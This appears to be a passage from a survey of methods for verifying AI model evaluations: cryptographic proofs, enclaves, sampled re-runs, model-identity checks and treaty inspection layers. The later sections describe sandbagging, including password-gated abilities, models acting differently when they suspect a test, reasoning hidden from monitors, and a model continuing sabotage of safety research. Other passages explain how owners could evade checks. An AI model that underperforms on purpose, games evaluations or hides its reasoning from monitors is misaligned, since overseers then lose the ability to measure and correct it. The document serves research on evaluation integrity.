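The zkGPT figure comes from *zkComposer*, in which Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) ran zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores. The same machine calculated the model's response in 0.09 seconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. Splitting the proof into parts that the machine could work on at the same time made proving up to 6.84 times faster.

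DeepProve, another system, also runs on ordinary processors. It proved 57 tokens a minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Short prompts save relatively little time. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that in tests of DeepProve on GPT-2, increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8.

Solberg's Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so 1,000 of them would cost $64, take about 26 hours on one GPU, and fill about 140 gigabytes. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, and he therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

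Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. At its reported speed of 111 tokens a second on one H100, proving 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens would take about 2.6 hours. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the text, so the default would suit a multiple-choice test. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a text as an efficient server takes to read it. That seems acceptable for a test that a company runs a few times a year.

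A more serious drawback is that both systems prove the answers of an integer version of the model, not the original. The proofs need exact whole numbers, but commercial models calculate with floating-point numbers, which computers round at each step, so the owner has to convert the model. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions. Its versions of two other models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. Such differences would be tolerable for an exam score, but perhaps not for a test in which one dangerous reply matters.

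Song proposes proving randomly chosen parts of the original floating-point calculation instead. With the default settings, a company could fake just under half of the computation without being caught. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money would involve faking more than that. But an owner trying to pass a safety test might only need to change a few answers, which could stay under the limit.

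### A cheaper check on the model's internal numbers

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much faster method. While the model runs, the owner commits to its activations, the numbers that its neurons produce. The evaluator then picks a random neuron in the output layer and asks the owner for its value, the values of the neurons that feed into it, and the connecting weights. The evaluator checks that these inputs and weights give the stated value, then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

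On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The evaluator's check took about 12 milliseconds, and the data totaled 3.4 megabytes.

This method reveals real weights and activations, so the owner of a closed model would disclose a little of it in every check. Its guarantee is also weaker. The formal argument covers an owner that runs a substantially different model and submits that model's activations, but not one that invents activations to fit a false answer. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of inventing them. In their main attack on Llama-2, they searched for matching activations and tested about 3.5 million paths, none of which came close to passing. But an owner with a lot of money at stake may find a better attack.

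### Calculating with shared secrets

Secure multi-party computation, which began with Yao's millionaires' problem, could also hide the questions from the owner. In a common form, the parties split every secret number into random-looking shares. Suppose one of the weights is 7, and the parties work with remainders after division by 101. The owner picks a random number, 23, keeps it and sends the evaluator 85. The two shares add up to 108, which leaves a remainder of 7, but the evaluator can't learn anything about the weight from 85 alone. The evaluator writes its questions as numbers and splits them in the same way.

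To add two secrets, each party adds its own shares. Multiplying a weight w by an input x takes more work. The parties prepare shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab. They then tell each other their shares of w − a and x − b, which look random, and use the identity

wx = ab + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

to calculate shares of wx. Repeating such steps takes them through the whole model. At the end they combine only their shares of the score. Each party uses its own computer, so neither has to trust hardware that the other chose.

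Every multiplication of secrets requires messages, as do the comparisons and other functions between a model's layers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) calls the overhead significant and attributes a large part of it to this communication. The running time depends heavily on the distance between the computers. Suppose, as an invented example, that each token requires 1,000 rounds of messages. If a round takes 50 milliseconds between two countries, a 200-token answer takes almost three hours. If the computers are in the same building and a round takes 0.1 milliseconds, the answer takes 20 seconds plus the time for calculation. The parties can process many prompts in the same rounds, but the amount of data still grows with every prompt.

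Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, present what they call an efficient protocol for hiding a user's query and checking the result. The protocol is for models with public weights, so it could keep an evaluator's test questions secret but not a developer's weights.

Secret sharing doesn't show that the owner supplied the right model, just as Yao's procedure couldn't stop Alice from pretending to have a different fortune. Wang notes that when the inputs are hidden, a third party can't confirm that the claimed model ran. The parties could require a proof that the shares match a published commitment, though this would take more computation. They would also need protection against a party that alters its shares midway, because the simplest versions of secret sharing rely on everyone following the steps.

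### Running part of the test again

A less elegant method is to repeat some of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help secure. The evaluator supplies the machines and makes sure nobody tampers with them. The owner controls the building, watches the evaluator's staff and limits what information can leave, so it can load its model weights onto the cluster without letting them out.

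The evaluator still has to trust the cluster's chips, but it can choose them. If the owner normally uses chips that the evaluator distrusts, the owner can convert its code to run on others. The evaluator could also simulate the distrusted chips in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this would be about 10,000 times slower and practical only on a very small scale.

Suppose the owner has already run the test and handed over a full record of the answers. The evaluator picks k of them at random and repeats them on the cluster. If a share f of the answers is false, each pick has a chance 1 − f of landing on a genuine one. All k are genuine with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false answer is

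1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 percent of the answers are false, an evaluator that re-runs 60 answers chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of catching the fraud. If 1 percent are false, it needs about 300 re-runs. In general, a 95 percent chance requires about 3/f re-runs, where f is the fraction of answers that are false, however long the test is. The chance is slightly higher in a short test because the evaluator never picks the same answer twice. For example, if 10 of 1,000 answers are false, an evaluator that re-runs 300 has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one.

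Re-running a random sample of the answers is enough to protect a score. An owner that falsifies 1 percent of the answers can raise its score by at most one percentage point, which is less than the chance error in most benchmarks. The method works badly when a single answer matters. If a model gave usable instructions for making a virus in one of 1,000 replies and the owner replaced that reply, the evaluator would have to re-run 950 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding it. The evaluator might as well run the whole test on the cluster, which would also keep the questions hidden from the owner.

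The owner must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the evaluator will check, and it must get only one attempt. Song's system chooses its samples by hashing the owner's own data, so it has to allow for an owner that secretly retries until it gets a favourable sample. Five random checks would normally catch someone who fakes half of the work with 97 percent confidence. Song requires 105 in each of three groups, enough to withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts. An evaluator who draws the sample by rolling dice in front of the owner avoids this problem.

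### When honest machines disagree

The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false answer and never flags an honest owner's answer as false. In practice, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt on two machines, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel processes, and the order can vary with the chip, the software and the number of other prompts it is handling.

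These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one a language model picks. Because the model picks each token based on the ones before it, the rest of the output may then change too.

One remedy is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to this and think all of them can be overcome. For example, the owner can record the starting numbers of its random-number generators. It can re-run whole batches of prompts, because in some models the answer to one prompt depends on the others in its batch. It can also switch to whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't change the result. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe Verde, a system that keeps floating-point numbers but fixes the order of operations so that different kinds of hardware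 give identical results.

The other remedy is to accept small differences. TAO, a system also described by Allen and colleagues, sets a tolerance for each type of operation using rounding theory and measurements on many machines. Ong's *TOPLOC* reduces the model's internal numbers to a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens, which a checker can compare even if it uses a different GPU. In Ong's tests, it flagged every dishonest run and no honest ones. A checker can also feed the recorded answer back into the model and test whether the model could plausibly have picked each token, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

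Tolerances leave some room for cheating. When two tokens are nearly tied, an owner could always choose the one that leads to the safer-sounding answer. Unless the evaluator supplies the random starting numbers, the owner could also try many and keep the best result. If a tolerant check catches a false answer only half the time, the evaluator needs 119 re-runs instead of 59 to detect fraud in 5 percent of answers with 95 percent confidence.

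If a calculation can be repeated exactly, the parties can also settle a dispute without repeating all of it. Each side commits to a record of its calculation, and they compare the states halfway through. If the states match, the disagreement lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until a single step remains, which a referee can check. For a calculation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 comparisons. Anchuri and colleagues designed a version for two competing servers that works as long as one of them is honest.

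### Comparing the routes

The last column uses the four-point scale from *Beyond Training*: "currently deployable", "near-term" (two to three years), "requires R&D" (five to ten years) and "speculative". The placements are rough judgements based on the evidence above, not the survey's own ratings.

| Route | Who must be trusted | What stays secret | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The chip manufacturer, and the host not to tamper with the machine | Weights and questions | About 1 to 74 percent slower | Currently deployable |
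| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody for the answers; the owner not to reuse the questions | Weights | About 70 to 90 times the computing time | Near-term |
| Proof without zero knowledge | The same | Neither, after enough proofs | About 40 to 50 times the computing time | Near-term, for open models |
| Check of internal numbers | The owner not to invent activations or reuse the questions | Neither | Milliseconds per answer | Requires R&D |
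| Secure multi-party computation | The owner to supply the right model | Weights and questions | High, mostly for communication | Requires R&D |
| Re-running a sample | The cluster's chips and both sides' guards; the owner not to reuse the questions | Weights | A guarded cluster and k extra runs | Near-term between companies, requires R&D between rival states |
| Running the whole test on the cluster | The cluster's chips and both sides' guards | Weights and questions | A guarded cluster and one full run | The same |

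*Beyond Training* rated none of its 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about rival states, but only if those states combine several independent methods and first solve a long list of engineering problems.

Companies could sooner use a combination of enclaves and proofs. They could run an integer version of the model in an enclave, which keeps the questions secret, and have the enclave publish a commitment to all the questions and answers. When the evaluator retires the questions a year later, it would pick 60 at random, and the owner would prove that the model gave those answers. At FlashProve's reported speed, 60 proofs for texts of 1,024 tokens would take around ten minutes, and longer answers would take more time. If the host had forged the attestation and falsified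 5 percent of the answers, the proofs would probably expose it, even if the chip manufacturer had helped. The parties would have to agree in advance that a refusal to provide the proofs counts as a failed test. Because the proofs can't undo a leak, the parties would still depend on the manufacturer to keep the questions secret during that year.

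## Whether the model tested is the model in use

An enclave, a proof or a re-run can show which weights answered the test questions, but not which weights later answer customers' questions. Often the only link between the two is the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a public name refers to a service whose parts the company changes when it chooses. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

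### What counts as the same model

Ristea and Mavroudis define identity as a relation between a name and a configuration. The configuration includes everything that can materially affect behaviour: the weights, the system prompt (instructions that the company puts before every conversation), tools, safety filters, settings such as the degree of randomness, and the software and hardware that run the model. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that the name i leads to on occasion c. The name is stable over a set of occasions C, such as all use in Europe for a year, if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. If the name is not stable, a test result may be true of the configuration tested, but nobody can tell whether it is true of the one they are using.

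Companies adjust their servers and software all the time, so if every difference counted, almost every result would lapse within days. The parties have to agree on which differences matter, and that depends on the test. A sensible rule is that a result carries over to a new configuration if the same test would give the same result there, within a margin set beforehand. The margin might be two points for an exam score, but it would be close to zero for a test of whether a model ever gives usable instructions for making a virus.

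Whether a result applies to the model in use also depends on whether it sets an upper limit on what the model can do or describes how the product behaves. If an evaluator tests a model with all its tools and no safety filters and finds that it can't help anyone make a virus, that result still holds if the company later adds a filter. But a finding that the product refuses dangerous requests no longer holds if the company removes a filter.

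Rounding a model's weights to compress it changes the hash completely but usually changes the behaviour only a little. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five open models with copies rounded to 8 bits. None of the copies lost more than half a point on MMLU, but one of the smaller models fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent on competition mathematics. The original's score is therefore a good first guess for the copy's, but the evaluator should check it by re-running part of the test.

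An update between test and release is more serious. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside evaluation and release. The GPT-4o episode shows that an update can noticeably change a model's behaviour even when its name stays the same. Further training should therefore void a result until the evaluator repeats the test.

A hash of the weights won't reveal changes the company makes to the software around them. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own interface doesn't have, so the same OpenAI model can give customers of the two services different answers. New tools matter more than filters for a ceiling on the model's capability. *Beyond Training* describes how software can turn a model of modest ability into a powerful agent by giving it tools and memory and letting it work in a loop.

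A company may also keep a stronger model for its own use. The test result for the public model is still correct, but readers may wrongly assume that the public model is the company's best. Comparing the tested model with the public one would not reveal the mistake, because the stronger model is neither of them.

The table applies these distinctions to the two kinds of result.

| Change after the test | "The model can't do this" | "The product refuses to do this" |
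|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to fewer digits | Stands after a spot check | Stands after a spot check |
| Further training | Void until repeated | Void until repeated |
| New system prompt | Usually stands | Void until repeated |
| New tools or memory | Void until repeated | Void until repeated |
| Safety filter removed | Stands if the test ran without the filter | Void until repeated |
| Stronger model kept for internal use | Stands, for the public model only | Stands, for the public model only |

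*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes writing such distinctions into regulation. A company would have to re-evaluate a model fully after a change that moved its benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly altered its refusals or gave it a new dangerous ability. If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drifted measurably, the company would have to update its documentation. It would also have to log every change to prompts, filters, tools and the like by a deadline. The obvious weakness is that companies could tune their models to the fixed prompts and let other answers drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the benchmarks regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, which would again require a way to run secret tests on closed models.

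### Tying the test to the product

Outsiders currently can't confirm that the model a company tested is the one it provides to users. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact, fixed version it tested, and some of its results are the highest score among several internal versions. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the interface runs the tested version. In its safety report on GPT-5, for example, OpenAI discusses "gpt-5-thinking", but its interface offers dated versions, and OpenAI doesn't specify in the report which of them produced the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases over nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall saw only public information, so some companies may keep better records internally.

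OpenAI offered a more specific label, a "system fingerprint" that came with each answer and was meant to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months in 2026 and collected 69,600 fingerprints. The name with the fewest different fingerprints, a version dated May 2024, returned 37, and the name with the most returned 223. This doesn't prove that the models' behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a move to different hardware might be enough to change it. But the fingerprint changes too often for an evaluator to use it to detect important changes.

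Scher and Thiergart propose comparing signed hashes of the weights and code used in the test with hashes of those in everyday use, much as the inference step of Attestable Audits does. The company could also hash the system prompt, the filters and the list of tools, each separately, so that an inspector could see which had changed without seeing its contents.

The hosting company Replicate already identifies each model it runs by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably take this as evidence that fixed identifiers are practical. Without an attestation, however, customers have only Replicate's word that the model with that hash produced their answers.

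Changing one digit of a model alters its hash as much as replacing the whole model. Scher and Thiergart therefore also suggest a tamper-evident record of changes, like programmers' version history. Each entry could contain the model's hash before and after a change, a description of the change, and a hash of the previous entry, so that nobody could rewrite an old entry without invalidating all the later ones. An inspector could then confirm that the released model is the tested one plus, say, a single round of training. The record would show what the company did to the model but not how much its behaviour changed, so the evaluator would still need to repeat some of the test.

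*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts for the work chips do while a model is in use. A receipt could show that the model had passed a required evaluation, or that certain safeguards were on.

### Detecting a substitute from outside

Evaluators can also repeat a test through the public interface and see whether the score is similar. This is the only check that a campaign group can do without the company's help, though the group may still need the company's permission. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies and found that six either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competitive use in terms broad enough to cover it. They propose legal protection for good-faith tests.

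Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that two models are the same, since Cai and colleagues found that compressed copies score almost the same as the originals on many benchmarks. They also tested programs trained to tell a model's text from its compressed copy's. These were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, although such programs can distinguish unrelated models with about 98 percent accuracy. A statistical comparison of many answers also did no better than chance when the compressed copy supplied a fifth of them. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because a company can tell it what to say. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token was more sensitive, but companies don't have to reveal those.

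*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the interface with an authentic copy of the model on the evaluator's own computer. The copy answers each prompt many times, and the evaluator ranks the interface's answer among the copy's. If both are the same model, the interface's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Zhu and colleagues report that this method detects substituted models better than earlier ones and uses queries that don't look like a test.

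Honest companies also cause differences, for instance by choosing another degree of randomness or adding a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to allow for this. The evaluator feeds each answer from the interface into an authentic copy of the model and measures the answer's surprise, which is higher when the copy assigns the answer a lower probability. The answer's score is z = S/√V, where S is its total surprise minus the expected amount and V is the variance of that total. A score of 3 means the answer was three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

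A company's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the evaluator adjusts how much randomness it assumes for the copy until the scores add up to roughly zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A substitute model tends to leave several. To set the alarm threshold, the evaluator runs the authentic copy under many legitimate settings and chooses a count that none of them exceeds more than 5 percent of the time.

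On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. The researchers then simulated services that used a different model for 10 percent of answers, or about 20 of every 200 requests. The table shows how often the method raised the alarm.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
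| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | A smaller model from the same family | 89% | 100% |

The method reliably catches an unrelated model but can miss an older version of the same one. In the case with a detection rate of zero, replacing a quarter of the answers raised the rate to only 7 percent. The same older version was much easier to catch when another host ran it, so the way a company runs a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it picks. In the tests on short answers, the researchers' version of Zhu and colleagues' method caught none of the main substitutes, but they had adapted the method and set its threshold to tolerate a wide range of honest settings.

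An evaluator with a 33 percent chance of catching a cheat should send more requests in a single round and recalculate the threshold, rather than repeat the same test. With 400 requests instead of 200, the detection rate rose from 33 to 62 percent. Ten independent rounds of the original test would give a 98 percent chance of at least one alarm when the service is cheating. But an honest service with a 3.5 percent false alarm rate, the highest measured in those conditions, would also have a 30 percent chance of setting off at least one.

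A bigger limitation is that the evaluator needs the weights of the advertised model, and only the owner of a closed model has them. A joint test could address this, because the enclave that ran the test has held the weights. The parties could agree to restart it later to score answers that the evaluator has collected from the public interface. The evaluator could collect these answers with ordinary prompts, so the owner would learn nothing about the secret test.

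Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that such outside checks can eventually detect unintended changes but can't prove a model's identity if the company knows what the evaluator looks for and tries to evade them. The checks are useful for catching careless updates and simple substitutions. If the company is determined to cheat, the parties would need attested hashes.

### What a perfect joint test leaves open

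Baker and colleagues consider what states would have to check if they agreed on rules for large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. They divide this checking into two goals, each with two parts.

- Declared uses follow the rules. (1.A) The models and their outputs were produced in the way the owner declared. (1.B) The models, data and code have the required properties.
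- There are no undeclared large-scale uses. (2.A) Known data centres are not doing any. (2.B) There are no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that could.

A perfect joint test establishes 1.B only for the model tested, and only within the scope of the test. It also establishes a small part of 1.A, the part about the answers given during the test, but it has no bearing on 2.A or 2.B. A state could submit a harmless model to a perfect test while running a more dangerous one elsewhere.

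A state that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would detect a false test result 95 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 percent of the time. The state would then build the hidden data centre, and the whole system would have about a 20 percent chance of catching it. Raising the detection rate for false test results to 99 percent would not change that.

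Inspectors could check a known data centre by accounting for its computing time. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work explains 6.5 million, the remaining 0.7 million would be enough to keep almost 1,000 chips busy all month. However, Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A training run that nominally needs 10²⁵ operations might use 1.5 × 10²⁵, so even an honest owner's figures may not add up.

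### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that states could combine, each of which could in principle cover all four parts.

Security features inside AI chips would give the most detailed information. A chip that can start only with approved system software could keep signed records of which model it ran on which data, along with a secure count of the records so that the owner couldn't delete one without being detected. But the other party would then be relying on evidence from the owner's own chips, which may not be secure enough. Intel counted 55 flaws that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and related security technology. Some flaws in chips can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

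Network taps don't rely on those chips. They are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors can compare this sample with the declared work. The taps can't keep everything, because a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program. Tapping the fastest links, which run between individual chips, would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware.

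Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. If a data centre uses more power than its declared work requires, it may also be running undeclared work. Owners could add these sensors to existing equipment, and inspectors could re-run samples of the work to check the declarations. The measurements are imprecise, though, so a small undeclared project could go undetected within the margin of error.

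Whistleblower programmes rely on the large number of people who would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. They also suggest anonymity and rewards for those who report violations. Scher and Thiergart would also guarantee them asylum.

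Interviews can expose a violation even when nobody means to reveal one, because people who are lying may contradict each other. Intelligence services can search for violations without the other state's cooperation, but they can't always share their evidence with other countries. Scher and Thiergart also warn that two important uses of advanced AI, cyber operations and the development of further AI, may be hard to detect from outside.

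In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that states could use the three approaches based on people with relatively little preparation. They expected that the technical ones could be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. They outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but these answers came from published research and 18 expert interviews, and many of the devices did not exist yet.

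The approaches can reinforce each other, because someone who tampers with a chip or a sensor usually needs accomplices who might talk. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, the three approaches that are ready soonest, each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 87.5 percent chance. But a government could defeat all three at once by confining the project to a few loyal people. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small, closely watched teams are a problem, and that automation could reduce the number of people who need to know.

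### Participation without honesty

Scher and Thiergart argue that trustworthy outside evaluations will almost certainly need a developer's participation, but not necessarily its honesty. A treaty could require developers to run every model in use inside an enclave that checks whether it is the model that was tested. If a developer lied about which model it was running, the hashes would not match. A refusal to take part would also be visible, and Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could treat it as a sign of a violation.

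This argument depends on secure hardware. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were unsure whether existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and they warned that high confidence could be several years away if the chips have flaws nobody can repair. Researchers forged attestations the following year, which supports their concern.

If the hardware isn't good enough, Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors with access to the code, or running tests in a data centre that both sides trust. A trusted data centre would protect the secrets, but the inspectors still might not know whether they had been given the right model. Inspectors who take part in the tests can rely less on the other side's honesty, but only for models they know about. For any other models, other states must either trust the declaration or have a good chance of finding the models it leaves out.

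### Who watches, and with what power

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that checks this extensive could expose secrets, slow innovation, and concentrate information and power. A sensor in a rival's data centre could be used for espionage or sabotage, and a government that knows about every large computing project on its territory could use that knowledge for other purposes.

To guard against spying, Baker and colleagues propose that all sides use the same simple, published designs for taps and sensors. The state under inspection could scan the devices for hidden additions, take some apart and physically limit how much data they send out. Inspectors would analyse sensitive material only in enclaves or jointly guarded computers that release little more than a verdict, and they would keep interviews to an agreed list of subjects. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors,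 even though these would make interviews more reliable, because governments could abuse them.

Chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue would concentrate power the most. They would make even a hidden data centre useless for forbidden work, but whoever grants the permission could shut down another country's AI industry. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. Another is to let the inspected state issue its own permissions while inspectors watch, so that the inspectors know which chips are running but can't switch them off.

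Baker and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing, which would keep inspectors away from ordinary businesses and home computers. But they aren't sure that an advanced model has to run on a large scale to be dangerous. As chips and algorithms improve, more powerful systems will also fall below any fixed threshold. They therefore expect verification to give people time to prepare defences against new abilities, but not to keep those abilities out of reach permanently. A longer delay might require limits on making and acquiring chips, and perhaps on research into better algorithms, which would be even more intrusive.

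## Whether the agreed test measures what the parties care about

An inspector may know that the model on the guarded server is the one in use, and that it scored 62 percent on the agreed test. If she wants to know whether the model could help an amateur make a virus, the test must also be valid, meaning that its score supports a conclusion about that ability. Secure enclaves, cryptographic proofs and hashes cannot check whether it does.

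Scher and Thiergart distinguish secure evaluations, in which nobody cheats and no secrets leak, from effective ones, which measure the right thing. They see security mostly as a set of narrow technical problems and effectiveness as a long scientific project. States could therefore solve every security problem involving chips and hashes and still be unable to verify many of the properties they care about.

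A high score on an ability test is easier to interpret than a low one, because a model that correctly answers hard questions it has never seen must have the ability to answer them. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the evaluator asked the questions badly or that the model is holding back. In tests of behaviour, good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. A joint test is therefore better at revealing problems with a model than at showing that the model is safe, which is what owners usually want it to show.

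### Abilities that the evaluator fails to draw out

Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show its full ability. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the methods used by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the 2024 enclave trial under its old name. Its staff reword prompts, adjust settings such as the degree of randomness, and look for ways around the model's safeguards. They also fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular kind of task) and build software that gives it tools or queries it repeatedly. The institute wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to match the most a motivated user could achieve.

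Persistence alone can make a large difference. If a model completes a task in 2 percent of attempts, an evaluator who tries once will probably record a failure. A criminal who tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same tasks used for scoring. UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. It also wants regular talks with the company's engineers, who know best how to get good work out of their model. In a double-blind test, the engineers can't advise on questions they haven't seen, but they could help the evaluator practise on mock questions.

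The parties could agree on how much effort to spend on elicitation, but they can't show that more effort would have found nothing more. Scher and Thiergart think proving sufficient elicitation may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

### Models trained to fail

An owner that wants its model to look harmless can train it to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It could train the model to give wrong answers about viruses, or to give right ones only when the prompt contains a password. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives this as a reason to keep tests secret, since an owner can't train a model to fail specific tasks that the owner doesn't know about. But an owner that expects a biology test can train its model to fail all advanced virology questions without seeing the ones on the test.

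A clumsy attempt to make a model look less capable than it is may be detectable. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that guesses should score about 25 percent. A score of 15 percent is more than three standard errors below that, so the model probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. A more careful owner would train its model to guess at random or to imitate a weaker model.

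Evaluators could then look for an uneven profile, such as expert chemistry alongside beginner's virology. However, the owner may have left virology out of the training data to make the model safer, a measure Scher and Thiergart suggest for a treaty. Fine-tuning might distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one, which a fixed list of questions can't do, because a little training on virology problems should restore a hidden ability faster than it could teach a missing one.

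A model might also underperform on purpose without its owner wanting it to. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), UK AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously.

### Models that suspect a test

Models now often consider that they might be in a test. UK AISI published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

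A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure from Anthropic's own audits that comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models.

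Neither figure shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this. The property that matters for a joint test is evaluation invariance, cheema's term for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test without making the results less valid.

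It is hard to measure by observation alone whether a model behaves the same when it suspects a test as when it doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 5 percent when it doesn't. An evaluator would need roughly 600 runs of each kind to detect the difference reliably. If the model suspects a test 96 percent of the time, collecting 600 unsuspecting runs takes about 15,000 runs. Even then, the tasks that raised no suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways.

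It would be more efficient to use steering, which means changing the belief directly by altering the numbers inside the model that represent it, and then watch what the model does. Apollo Research (2026) notes that an alignment evaluation of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, used steering, and argues that outside evaluators need the same access to a model's internals. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from that access, but the arithmetic above supports its argument.

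Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models UK AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning if they know a monitor is watching.

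UK AISI advises caution about its own results for the same reason. In one set of tests, it gave models unfinished attempts to sabotage safety research and checked whether they would continue them. Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, and another Claude model, Opus 4.7, never did. Opus 4.7 may be safer, or it may be better at recognising a test.

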